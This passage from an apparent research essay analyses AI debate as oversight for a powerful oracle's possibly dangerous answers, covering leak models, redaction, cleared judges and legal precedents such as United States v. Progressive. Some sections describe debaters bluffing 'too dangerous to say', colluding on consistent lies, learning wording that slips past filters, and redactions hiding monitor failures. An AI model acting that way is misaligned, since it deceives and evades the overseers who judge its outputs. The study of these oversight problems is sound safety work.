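The value of $k$ depends on how far a leak spreads and how much the argument adds to the answer. It is below 1 if a judge tells one friend who does nothing with the information. It can be well above 1 for a hidden hazard, because most of the danger then comes from the argument. A review with three judges fails once $k$ is above about 1.4, so on these numbers a review can fail for hidden hazards, where debate is most useful.

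Operators could estimate $f$ by running answers they already know are harmless through the review. Estimating $s$ is harder, because a test has to use known dangers, and judges may do worse on dangers that nobody has thought of. Nobody knows $p$, $H$, $r$ or $k$ for the answers of a powerful oracle, and an estimate of $H$ could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The right value of $t$ is also uncertain, because a leak matters less once other people have discovered the same thing. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) cites a 1970 Pentagon task force that thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and expected that others might know it within one. If a danger would become public in three years anyway, only leaks in those three years count, and twelve judges pass, with 0.84 against 0.89. Withholding the answer would then also prevent less harm,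 which lowers $H$.

The formula leaves out the harm done by what a defender reveals when the judge releases the answer, and by news that a review took place. Such news did much of the damage in the best-documented court case over a dangerous text.

### United States v. Progressive

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He wanted to show that official secrecy protected very little, and had spent six months reading public documents, visiting weapons factories and asking questions. In February the editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's facts. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government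 sued to stop publication.

The government was in the critic's position and the magazine in the defender's. The judge, Robert Warren, had to decide a question of weapons physics mainly from sworn written statements. The physicist Hans Bethe swore for the government that the article described the essential design of the weapon and that its ideas were not in the public literature. Scientists on the magazine's side listed public sources for those ideas. Warren (1979) explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that he decided against appointing his own panel of experts because it would only add to the opinions he already had. He found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide but could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a bomb sooner.

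Warren based his decision partly on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct a mistaken ban, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. In the comparison above, $H$ would be very large. He offered the two sides mediation by a panel of five people with security clearances. When they did not agree, he banned publication of the disputed parts on 26 March, pending a full trial.

Much of the argument took place in closed filings, and the public saw versions with passages removed. The magazine's lawyers got security clearances to read the secret documents. Morland and the editors refused to apply because they thought a clearance would restrict what they could write later. As a result, their lawyers could not tell them everything in the case. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) that he was not even allowed to confirm or deny what other people had published.

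These precautions did not protect the secret, partly because the lawsuit confirmed it. DeVolpi and colleagues, physicists with no access to hydrogen bomb secrets, had reviewed a draft before the government stepped in and could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched real weapons. Government officials then swore in public that his description was essentially right. One weapons physicist added that the American design was far better than any other known type, so another country could learn what to pursue without ever seeing the article. One affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a selection the magazine published, describes certain lines as a general account of the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bombs. In a closed memorandum, the government admitted that suing had confirmed the article as "essentially correct".

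In April, DeVolpi and colleagues wrote to a senator to complain about the public affidavits. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and a student newspaper printed it anyway.

The argument also led to a correction of the article. Morland had got an important step wrong, and his side's lawyers explained the mistake in a closed brief, presumably to show that the article was less useful than the government claimed. As with the jammed key, explaining the flaw showed how to fix it. In September the government allowed those passages into the public version of the brief, and Morland printed the correction in the magazine.

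The case also led other people to search for the information, including a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel* who published what he had pieced together from public libraries. The defendants showed that officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years. They asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that the secret was already out. He refused in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979). He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

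Warren dismissed the newspaper articles as speculation. He quoted an earlier judgment that readers discount a reporter's guess but believe an official in a position to know. That was a good reason to treat the articles as less dangerous than Morland's, but it also explains why the government's affidavits were so revealing.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, had worked out his own design from public material and described it in a letter to another senator, partly to show how much an outsider could deduce. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, saying that the letter had revealed the secret. DeVolpi and colleagues think that the reports on the library shelves had already ruined the case, and that the letter let the government withdraw before an appeal court could rule on its powers. They had helped the defence,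 so their view of the government's motives is partisan. But the government's own lawyers admitted that the lawsuit confirmed the article.

None of these disclosures required a judge or a cleared lawyer to break a promise, so the information would have spread even if the leak rate $r$ had been zero. People with clearances still came under suspicion. Officials thought that government scientists might have passed secrets to Hansen and others, and the Justice Department investigated for about a year before announcing that it would not prosecute anyone. Two of the scientists behind *Born Secret* had obtained clearances to help the defence and believed that they were among the suspects, an example of what Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard.

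An oracle's operator could avoid some of this by holding the debate in private, and could destroy an answer that nobody else has seen, whereas other people already had copies of Morland's article. But whoever asked the question will notice if no answer comes back. A locksmith who asks about worn keys and is told that a panel has withheld the answer learns that the question leads to something dangerous, and may work out the rest.

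## Showing the judge only part of the argument

An operator can also reduce exposure by showing the judge less of the argument. If the judge never learns how to stop the master key from jamming, the judge can't repeat it, and a thief won't find it in the transcript. But the judge then has less information for deciding whether the answer is dangerous.

### Four forms of partial disclosure

*Redaction* removes details from a finished argument. The critic writes out its full case, a redactor removes whatever a burglar could use, and the judge reads what remains. The redactor, whether a person or a program, has to read everything and recognise the dangerous parts, so a human redactor is exposed to the content instead of the judge. Readers can also still learn something useful from the redacted text. From "On locks made by (removed), measure the (removed) of any tenant's key", a reader can infer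 that a tenant's key is enough and that one measurement matters.

A *general description* replaces details with vaguer words, much as a court may give one side a summary of secret evidence. The critic says that part of an ordinary key reveals something about the master key, without naming the part. The judge can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true. If the defender denies a premise, the critic must be more specific or risk losing.

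*Verified quotation* lets the debaters quote a source that the judge can't see. A program marks each quotation as genuine if its words appear in the source. This works well when the danger is plain, because the critic can show the judge the worst line of a recipe without revealing the rest. It works badly when the hazard is hidden. The oracle's answer about worn keys never mentions master keys, so the critic has to explain the connection in its own words, which the program can't verify.

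*Single-path debate* limits the debaters to one line of argument, as in the prime-counting example. They can be as specific as they like about the claim in dispute but leave the rest of the argument unexplained.

| Form | What the judge might read in the key-cutting debate |
|---|---|
| Redaction | The critic's full case with the lock, the measurement and the correction struck out |
| General description | "On one common lock, part of an ordinary key reveals something about the master" |
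| Verified quotation | The oracle's own sentence about how precisely its procedure measures a worn key |
| Single-path debate | Everything about whether the finished key would jam, and little about the other steps |

### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose each claim rests on $b$ further claims, and it takes $d$ levels to reach something the judge can check directly. The tree then holds roughly $b^d$ claims, most of them at the bottom, and the judge sees about $d$ of them, one at each level. If $b$ is 4 and $d$ is 6, the judge sees six claims out of several thousand. If only one of the 4,096 claims at the bottom were hazardous and the debaters picked their path at random, the judge would see it about once in 4,096 debates.

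The judge sees only a tiny share of the argument tree, but it may well be the most dangerous share, because debaters choose strategically which claims to argue about. The defender gains nothing by disputing a claim that the judge can see is true, and the critic gains nothing by defending one that the defender accepts. They end up arguing about a claim that decides the verdict and that the judge wouldn't accept without help. In a debate about misuse, that is often the know-how that a burglar lacks, such as how to keep a particular master key from jamming, which hardly anybody knows. They have no reason to argue about what a master key does, because everybody knows that.

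Enforcing a single path would still have helped in the key-cutting debate. The defender kept conceding a point and raising a new objection, although Irving and colleagues wanted a debater who switches arguments to lose. A strict judge would have ended the debate when the defender accepted that a tenant's key carries information about the master. The transcript would then have named the lock, the key to start from and the part of it that matters, but not the setting, the correction or the way to narrow down the possibilities.

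But a defender that gets only one objection will choose it more carefully. It will probably say straight away that the finished key would jam, and the critic will answer with the correction. The judge then learns the step that might have taken a burglar longest to discover, but not the easier ones. This reduces exposure meaningfully if the other steps are also difficult, but only slightly if any locksmith could supply them.

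### Checking a single step

The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced them with debaters that have realistic limits, and also cut the judge's work. In the simplest version:

1. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning.
2. The other debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
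3. The judge checks only that step.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model searches for studies, decides which to include and runs the statistics, explaining each choice. Suppose it excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the other model objects, human raters check that study but not the rest of the review. The first model wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

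The researchers proved that a fixed number of human judgements can be enough to judge a debate, however long the reasoning is, provided that people could in principle have checked all of it. When human judgement is uncertain, the proof also assumes that slight changes in individual judgements would not change the conclusion much.

In a doubly-efficient debate about misuse, the critic would write out every step of the burglary, including the steps nobody disputes. The defender would name one step, and the judge would see only that step and whatever is needed to check it. This reduces the judge's exposure from about $d$ claims to one, but the transcript then contains complete instructions for the burglary, most of which would never be written down in an ordinary debate.

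The full transcript can be far longer than the part the judge reads. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge can check the result of a logical circuit with $s$ components by reading at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a circuit with about a million components, that limit is 23 bits, while one debater writes more than a million. The researchers counted only what the judge reads because they wanted to save human time, and they note that the full transcript may be substantially longer. An operator concerned about leaks has to count both, since the transcript was already five times as likely to leak as any one judge in the earlier leak model.

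Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the second debater because they doubt that two AI models would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. In their main method, a single model sends short checksums that tie it to a long list of questions and answers, then hands over only the entries the judge asks for. This could keep most of a dangerous argument out of the judge's records. But a few spot checks are enough only when the conclusion would survive a few wrong answers. Chen and colleagues point out that if the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. A burglary method depends on every answer in this way, because one bad cut makes the key jam. Spot checks would better suit a claim that rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

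All these methods also assume that someone can find the faulty step. A dishonest critic might write such a long and confusing account of a supposed misuse that the defender can't find the mistake in a reasonable time, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial answer. One model splits its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, which it can sometimes do without finding the exact flaw. The first model still has to write the parts down, so any hazardous details in them enter the transcript.

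### Experiments with hidden texts

Several experiments have tested how accurately judges decide when they see only what the debaters show them. Most used questions about long stories, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. None used hazardous material, so they measure how partial disclosure affects accuracy but not how much harm it prevents.

In the earliest experiments, the judges could still look at the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters and to copy out one to three short passages as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. On one large group of questions, they chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the copied passages as well, and 71.7% when they also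 had the arguments, so the arguments did not improve accuracy beyond what the passages achieved.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave each side a counter-argument and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges were right 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages. The difference was not significant.

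The results improved once researchers withheld the story from judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly student debaters to argue before human judges, who saw only the arguments and quotations marked as genuine. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

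| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The debates in the first row quoted only 3.5% of the story on average. Quotations made up a little over a quarter of what the debaters wrote, and the rest was their own account of what happens in the story. The 3.5% figure leaves out that account, even though a good paraphrase of a burglary manual, for example, would be as useful to a burglar as a quotation.

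Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, with AI debaters and an AI judge. The judge did worse with arguments alone than with both together, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did much better with quotations alone. This agrees with the 2022 finding that passages helped and arguments didn't. When the danger is plain in the text, the rule that reveals least may therefore also produce the best verdicts. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. A critic explaining a hidden hazard often lacks verified evidence, even when it is telling the truth.

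Shorter debates might also reduce exposure with little loss of accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, even though they had seen less material. Human judges may need longer debates. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

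Hiding the text still makes judges less accurate, even when they hear a debate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges who could read the whole story scored 92.5%, about 17 points more than those who heard a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same pattern across a wider range of questions. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and hid a source article from the AI judges in three of them. On those three, judges who heard a debate did better than judges who answered without the article, but no better than judges who read it. On most of the other tasks, where nothing was hidden, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

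Accuracy on story questions differs from the share of dangerous answers that a judge catches. Still, the three-judge review in the earlier comparison stopped being worthwhile when that share fell from 95% to 93%, so losing even a few points could outweigh the benefit of better secrecy.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because the debaters were people or models from 2023 and 2024. The work from 2026, such as Google's mathematics experiment and the detective-story experiment, doesn't measure how much information about a dangerous answer a judge can safely go without.

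### "Too dangerous to say"

A critic that is allowed to withhold details can withhold all of them, saying only that the answer is dangerous and that the reason is too dangerous to state. The judge can't tell whether this is true or a bluff.

Irving and colleagues dealt with a similar problem, in which a debater claims that a question is too hard to answer. They wanted judges to accept this claim only if the debater could justify it, because otherwise debaters could win any debate by claiming not to know. A critic that says its reason must stay secret can't justify itself in the same way, because the justification is the information it is withholding. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the judge without revealing the reason, if anyone could construct one for such a claim.

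Under the assumptions of the earlier comparison, a critic who argues openly wins 95% of debates about dangerous answers and 10% of debates about safe ones. Suppose the judge accepts a share $u$ of secrecy pleas, without being able to tell which are honest. Pleading then works better than arguing openly when $u$ is above 95% for a dangerous answer, but when it is above only 10% for a safe one. So a judge who accepts pleas often enough that honest critics withhold their arguments also gives critics a reason to make false pleas about safe answers. The critic then wins nearly every debate, and the result is almost the same as discarding every answer without a debate.

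Judges are unlikely to avoid this problem by sensing when a model is lying. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how persuasive AI models were when arguing for true and false claims. People who were initially unsure found both equally persuasive. People who were already confident in the truth resisted false arguments better, but 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In a debate, an opponent can expose some falsehoods, but has nothing specific to attack when a debater says that part of its argument is too dangerous to show.

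Random checks would help more. Suppose a win is worth 1 point to the critic and a loss 0. A trusted reviewer hears the secret reason behind a share $a$ of pleas, and the judge accepts all the others. If the reviewer catches every bluff, and the critic loses 5 points each time, bluffing earns

$$(1-a) - 5a$$

on average. Arguing openly for the danger of a safe answer earns 0.10, so bluffing stops paying once $a$ is above 15%. The reviewer would then hear about one secret reason in seven, and nobody else would hear any. If the reviewer catches only half the bluffs, the share has to rise to 30%.

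This could work quite well in training, where a model goes through thousands of debates and learns from the average result. It is less reassuring for a single answer with very high stakes, because the judge accepts most pleas on trust. The method still needs a reviewer who can safely hear dangerous reasons.

### Charging the critic for what it reveals

Instead of letting the critic stay silent, developers could let it speak and reduce its reward according to how much it reveals. Suppose that a hint wins 85% of debates about a plainly dangerous answer and full instructions win 95%. Somebody scores disclosure from 0 to 1, giving the hint 0.1 and the instructions 0.9. If the critic's reward is its chance of winning minus $\lambda$ times that score, it prefers the hint when

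$$0.85 - 0.1\lambda > 0.95 - 0.9\lambda,$$

which holds for any $\lambda$ above 0.125. The critic would choose to say nothing and lose only if $\lambda$ were above 8.5. Developers would therefore have plenty of room for error in setting the penalty.

The penalty works less well for hidden hazards, which the judge can't recognize without the details. If a hint wins only 30% of the time, the critic gives full instructions until $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.81, so a lower penalty achieves nothing. Above that level, the critic switches to the hint, and the judge releases 70% of the dangerous answers. The penalty is therefore useful only for removing details that the critic didn't need to convince the judge.

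Developers also have to decide how the critic's penalty affects the defender's score. If the defender receives the points the critic loses, the game stays zero-sum, but the defender gains by making the critic reveal more, and a false denial is a good way to do that. If both debaters lose points, they share an interest in a short, bland debate that leaves the judge uninformed. Irving and colleagues had a related worry that if both debaters were rewarded for honesty, they might learn to collude on consistent lies.

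Another suggestion is to let judges award scores between −1 and 1 instead of a plain win or loss, to discourage losing debaters from gambling. A judge could use these scores to give a smaller win to a critic that revealed more than it needed to. But the judge would have to know how much was needed, and would already have heard the unnecessary information.

The judge, a specialist or an AI filter could measure disclosure, but each has a weakness. The judge may not recognise which details are dangerous. A specialist would recognise them, but would be one more person who knows the method. An AI filter avoids exposing another person, but Li and colleagues found that existing moderation tools do poorly on written reasoning. A critic trained against a filter would also learn to describe a burglary in words that the filter misses.

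A filter could be useful for scoring the critic's statements but hopeless at judging the oracle's answer directly, because recognising a danger that the critic has spelled out is much easier than finding one hidden in a text about worn keys. The debate could therefore still be necessary. The filter would probably still overlook unfamiliar kinds of danger.

A word limit is the only measure that can be applied without understanding the subject. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words, the same limit used in Google's mathematics experiment, and for the same reason. This stops a critic from writing a manual, but one sentence is enough to give the correction that keeps the key from jamming.

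### Withholding details in practice

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity read both papers in full. In December it advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

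Governments and scientists then needed a way to share the missing details with researchers and health officials who had a good reason to have them, but nobody produced a workable one in time. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board read revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It decided that the revised papers posed less immediate danger than it had thought, and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

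The redaction would not have protected the board, whose members had already read everything. Anyone following the public argument over it could also learn that the experiments had worked and that the missing details were valuable. Details are also hard to keep secret when many people need them for good purposes. Fewer people need the details in a debate transcript, but the faulty lock's manufacturer does, because it can't repair the lock without knowing what is wrong.

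A 2025 paper in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues, on software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, came with the kind of system that was missing in 2012. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them must say who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and anyone who receives it signs an agreement on its use. The arrangement also includes long-term funding and a way to release material that no longer needs protection.

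An operator could divide a debate transcript in the same way. The public might see only the verdict, the lock's maker a description of the fault, and a few people the full argument. Someone would still have to read the whole transcript to assign the tiers, and everyone else would have to trust that person.

Judges who see only part of an argument have to trust that the rest would not have changed their minds. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence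 suggested.

Redaction can easily produce this kind of bias, even when the redactor is honest. An example of a monitor failing also shows readers how to evade it, so a redactor will naturally want to remove it, while examples of the monitor working can usually stay. In a debate, the redactor would likewise remove the critic's most convincing points, because they are the most useful to a burglar, and leave most of the defender's reassurances in place. A judge who doesn't allow for this will release too many dangerous answers.

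Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reach a similar conclusion about outside testing of AI models. They describe three levels of access, from typing in questions and reading the replies to examining a model's inner workings and retraining it. They argue that testers with little access, information or time are more likely to miss dangerous abilities. Wider access makes leaks more damaging, but they think companies can probably manage that risk with measures such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Some of these measures would also suit a debate, although a confidentiality agreement gives little reassurance if a leak could cause a catastrophe.

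### Putting the pieces back together

Readers may be able to reassemble what the operator withheld. Suppose the burglary has five steps, and the operator holds several debates about the same answer with a new judge each time, to be surer of the verdict. Each debate settles on one step, so no judge learns more than one. If the steps come up at random, the average number of debates before all five have appeared is

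$$5\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15\right) \approx 11.4.$$

A thief who copies the transcripts of about a dozen debates will probably have the whole method, even though every judge has kept quiet and none could have carried out the burglary. In practice, debaters will favour the most disputed step, so the full method would take longer to emerge, but its hardest part would appear in the first debate.

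Combining differently redacted copies can also reveal details that a single copy hides. If each redactor independently hides 80% of the sensitive details, one copy reveals 20% of them, two copies together reveal 36%, and five reveal 67%. Real redactors would agree about the worst details more often than independent choices would predict. An operator can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same redacted version, but then everyone is missing the same information.

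Some of the pieces may come from outside the debate, like Morland's public documents or the old trade catalogue, and AI models have made it much easier to put such pieces together.

Extracts that are harmless separately can be hazardous together, so checking each one on its own will not catch the problem. Before releasing a new extract, the operator has to compare it with everything already shown to earlier judges or released in redacted copies and public statements. This requires a running list of all disclosures, which would itself be worth stealing because it puts the separated pieces in one place.

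## Choosing and clearing the judges

Redaction protects most readers, but somebody still has to see the dangerous part of the argument, if only to decide what everyone else may see. An operator can try to choose people who will judge the argument well and keep the dangerous part secret. A *cleared judge* is someone the operator has vetted and bound to secrecy.

### What clearing involves

Governments have the most experience of clearing people. Before an American official can read top-secret documents, investigators look into their debts, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts, and interview people who know them. The official then signs a lifelong promise of secrecy, and can lose the job or go to prison for breaking it. Even a cleared official may read a particular secret only if they need it for their work, which is called the *need-to-know* rule. The same rule would prevent a judge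 who heard one debate from reading the transcripts of the others.

Vetting can help a good deal even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would sell a burglary method, and vetting rejects 80% of those people along with 10% of the honest ones. The chance that a panel of five includes someone who would sell falls from 4.9% to 1.1%. Nobody knows the true rates, though, because an agency learns that its vetting failed only when it catches someone it had cleared.

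Vetting has sometimes failed badly. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a top-secret clearance, posted intelligence documents in an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends. His superiors had already caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his work and told him to stop, but they had not enforced the need-to-know rule.

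Clearing judges also doesn't remove the risk after they leave the panel, because they will still remember any dangerous method they learned, such as how to cut a master key. A judge who was trustworthy when cleared may be in debt or bitter ten years later, so the operator would have to keep in touch with former judges for as long as the method is dangerous. Prosecuting a judge who leaks may deter others, but it doesn't make the method secret again.

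### Experts and laypeople

A locksmith would judge the key-cutting debate better than a layperson would. The locksmith would know whether a worn key can be measured that precisely, and might notice a flaw that neither debater had mentioned. An expert also needs less explanation. The critic might convince a locksmith just by pointing to the right part of the key, which would keep the setting and the correction out of the transcript.

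With an expert judge, the transcript is safer because the debaters can leave out more detail, but the judge poses a greater risk. A locksmith, for example, could work out the missing details alone and has the tools to use them.

The investigation of the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 shows the risk of relying on a small pool of experts. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher who had helped investigators examine the powder. He died in 2008 before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, it had consulted the culprit because few other people were qualified to help.

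Experts often have a stake in the verdict too. The people who know the lock best work for its manufacturer and might prefer not to hear that it has a serious flaw. An operator could have a layperson give the verdict and let an expert answer only specific questions, such as whether a measurement is possible. The expert would then learn less, although a good one could guess a lot from the questions.

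### How many judges

A small panel is less likely to leak, but has fewer people to catch a mistake. The table below combines the earlier leak model and comparison of choices, assuming that each judge independently recognises 85% of dangerous answers, the majority decides, and the yearly leak rate is 0.1% for ten years. It leaves out support staff and the transcript. The average value is on the earlier scale, where discarding an answer unread is worth zero.

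| Judges | Dangerous answers caught | Chance of a leak | Average value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.0% | −0.69 |
| 3 | 93.9% | 3.0% | +0.01 |
| 5 | 97.3% | 4.9% | +0.15 |
| 7 | 98.8% | 6.8% | +0.10 |
| 9 | 99.4% | 8.6% | −0.02 |

With these numbers, a panel of five judges is best. If clearing judges cut the leak rate to a fifth of its value, the best panel would have nine, so one benefit of careful vetting is that it allows a larger panel.

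The assumption that judges make independent mistakes is optimistic, because they all hear the same debaters and a misleading argument that fools one will often fool the others. If five judges always agreed, they would catch no more dangerous answers than one judge but would leak about five times as often. An operator should therefore pick judges with different training and have them vote before they talk.

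The operator could start with one judge and call in others only when the first is unsure. That would keep exposure low in easy cases but miss the cases in which the first judge is confidently wrong. To find some of those, the operator could have another cleared judge hear a random sample of the debates.

### Dissent and accountability

Lawyers, reporters and other judges can point out a public court's mistakes, but hardly anyone can do this for a secret panel. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists usually hears only from the government, and from 1979 to 2012 it turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 requests. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the requests to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump. The court had approved all of those requests. A secret debate should do better because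 the defender can challenge the critic, but neither debater is likely to point out a bias that helps it win.

Judges who disagree with the panel have few ways to say so. After the US biosecurity board voted to let the bird flu papers be published, one of its members, Michael Osterholm, wrote to officials that the meeting had been arranged to produce that result. The public learned of his objection because somebody leaked the letter. He could criticise the procedure without repeating the science, but a judge who thinks the panel misunderstood a burglary method may have to describe the method to explain why.

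Whoever grants clearances can also use them against critics. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and the board that heard his case held his conduct on that issue against him, though it found him loyal. The commission based its final decision on his character and associations instead. The energy secretary annulled that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. Oppenheimer still knew the secrets he had learned, so losing his clearance mainly kept him out of later discussions.

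An oracle's operator has a commercial reason to prefer judges who release answers, so someone else should appoint and dismiss the judges. Fixed terms would also protect their independence, but each new judge is another person who knows dangerous information. Judges could record dissents for a separate cleared panel to read. The operator could publish how many answers the judges withheld and how well they did on test cases with known dangers, which would give outsiders some basis for assessing the judges without revealing any individual argument.

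### The burden on the judges

Nobody can give fully informed consent to learning a secret, because they would have to know the secret first. An operator can describe the general subject and let a candidate refuse, but the candidate won't know how hazardous the worst argument will be.

Afterwards, the judge can't discuss the material with a spouse or an ordinary therapist, and may have to accept limits on travel and publishing. These restrictions are especially hard on researchers. A cryptographer who has reviewed a secret attack may later have a similar idea independently and be unable to prove that it was independent. The editors of *The Progressive* refused clearances partly to avoid such limits on their own work. Researchers who refuse for the same reason may be the most active in their field, so the panel would lose some of its best candidates.

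Judges may also have to live with having withheld an answer that would have cured a disease, or released one that somebody later used to kill people, without being able to explain the decision in public. There is little direct evidence on how people cope with this. The nearest comparison is probably content moderation. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive posts had damaged their mental health. A written argument about locks or chemistry is much less upsetting to look at, but a moderator can quit and has no duty to guard what they saw.

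An operator should at least pay for legal advice and counselling for judges, and protect them from people who might threaten or bribe them. The counsellor would also need a clearance.

### How courts handle secret evidence

Courts have long had to decide cases with evidence too sensitive to reveal. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows.

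In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by six votes to three. It held that a court must decide for itself whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If the circumstances show such a danger, the court should not insist on reading the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". A court should examine the government's claim more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence. But no need overrides the claim once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

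This is the closest legal parallel to a critic who says that its reason is too dangerous to state. The Air Force later declassified the report, and in 2000 a victim's daughter found it online. It described poor maintenance, including missing heat shields, and gave no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeal court refused in 2005 on the grounds that the government might reasonably have wanted to protect information about the bomber itself. The appeal court may have been right about that, but the Supreme Court had accepted the claim of secrecy without any judge having read the report.

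The *Classified Information Procedures Act* of 1980 takes a different approach in American criminal trials. Congress passed it because defendants, often former officials, could threaten to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges. Under the act:

1. The defendant tells the court before the trial which secrets the defence expects to reveal.
2. The judge holds a closed hearing and decides which of them the defence can use.
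3. Prosecutors can offer a summary, or admit the relevant facts, instead of revealing a secret.
4. The judge accepts the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
5. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still refuses to reveal the secret, the judge can dismiss the charges.

The fourth step would make a good test for redacted debates. A summary would pass if it left the judge about as able to reach the right verdict as the full argument would. Someone who had read both versions would have to apply the test. The fifth step would work poorly in these debates. Prosecutors want a conviction, so the threat of dismissal makes them reveal what they can. If an operator punished a silent critic by releasing the answer, the public would bear the risk. If the operator withheld the answer instead, the critic would win by saying nothing.

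Britain uses *special advocates*, cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person in a closed hearing. After reading it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. It held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government could still withhold its sources and the details of the evidence, but if its case depended decisively on secret material, giving the suspect only general assertions was not enough.

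The government gave up the control orders against AF and another man rather than tell them more, as this duty required. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to extend the duty to every closed hearing, in the case of an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination.

In most of these procedures the judge may read the secret, and the court keeps it from one of the parties or from the public. In a debate about a dangerous answer, by contrast, both debaters already know the content or can work it out, so hiding it from them achieves little. The risk is that the judge or the public will learn it. A special advocate for the defender would therefore be pointless, but a cleared person could hear the full argument on behalf of an uncleared judge and report whether the critic's summary was fair.

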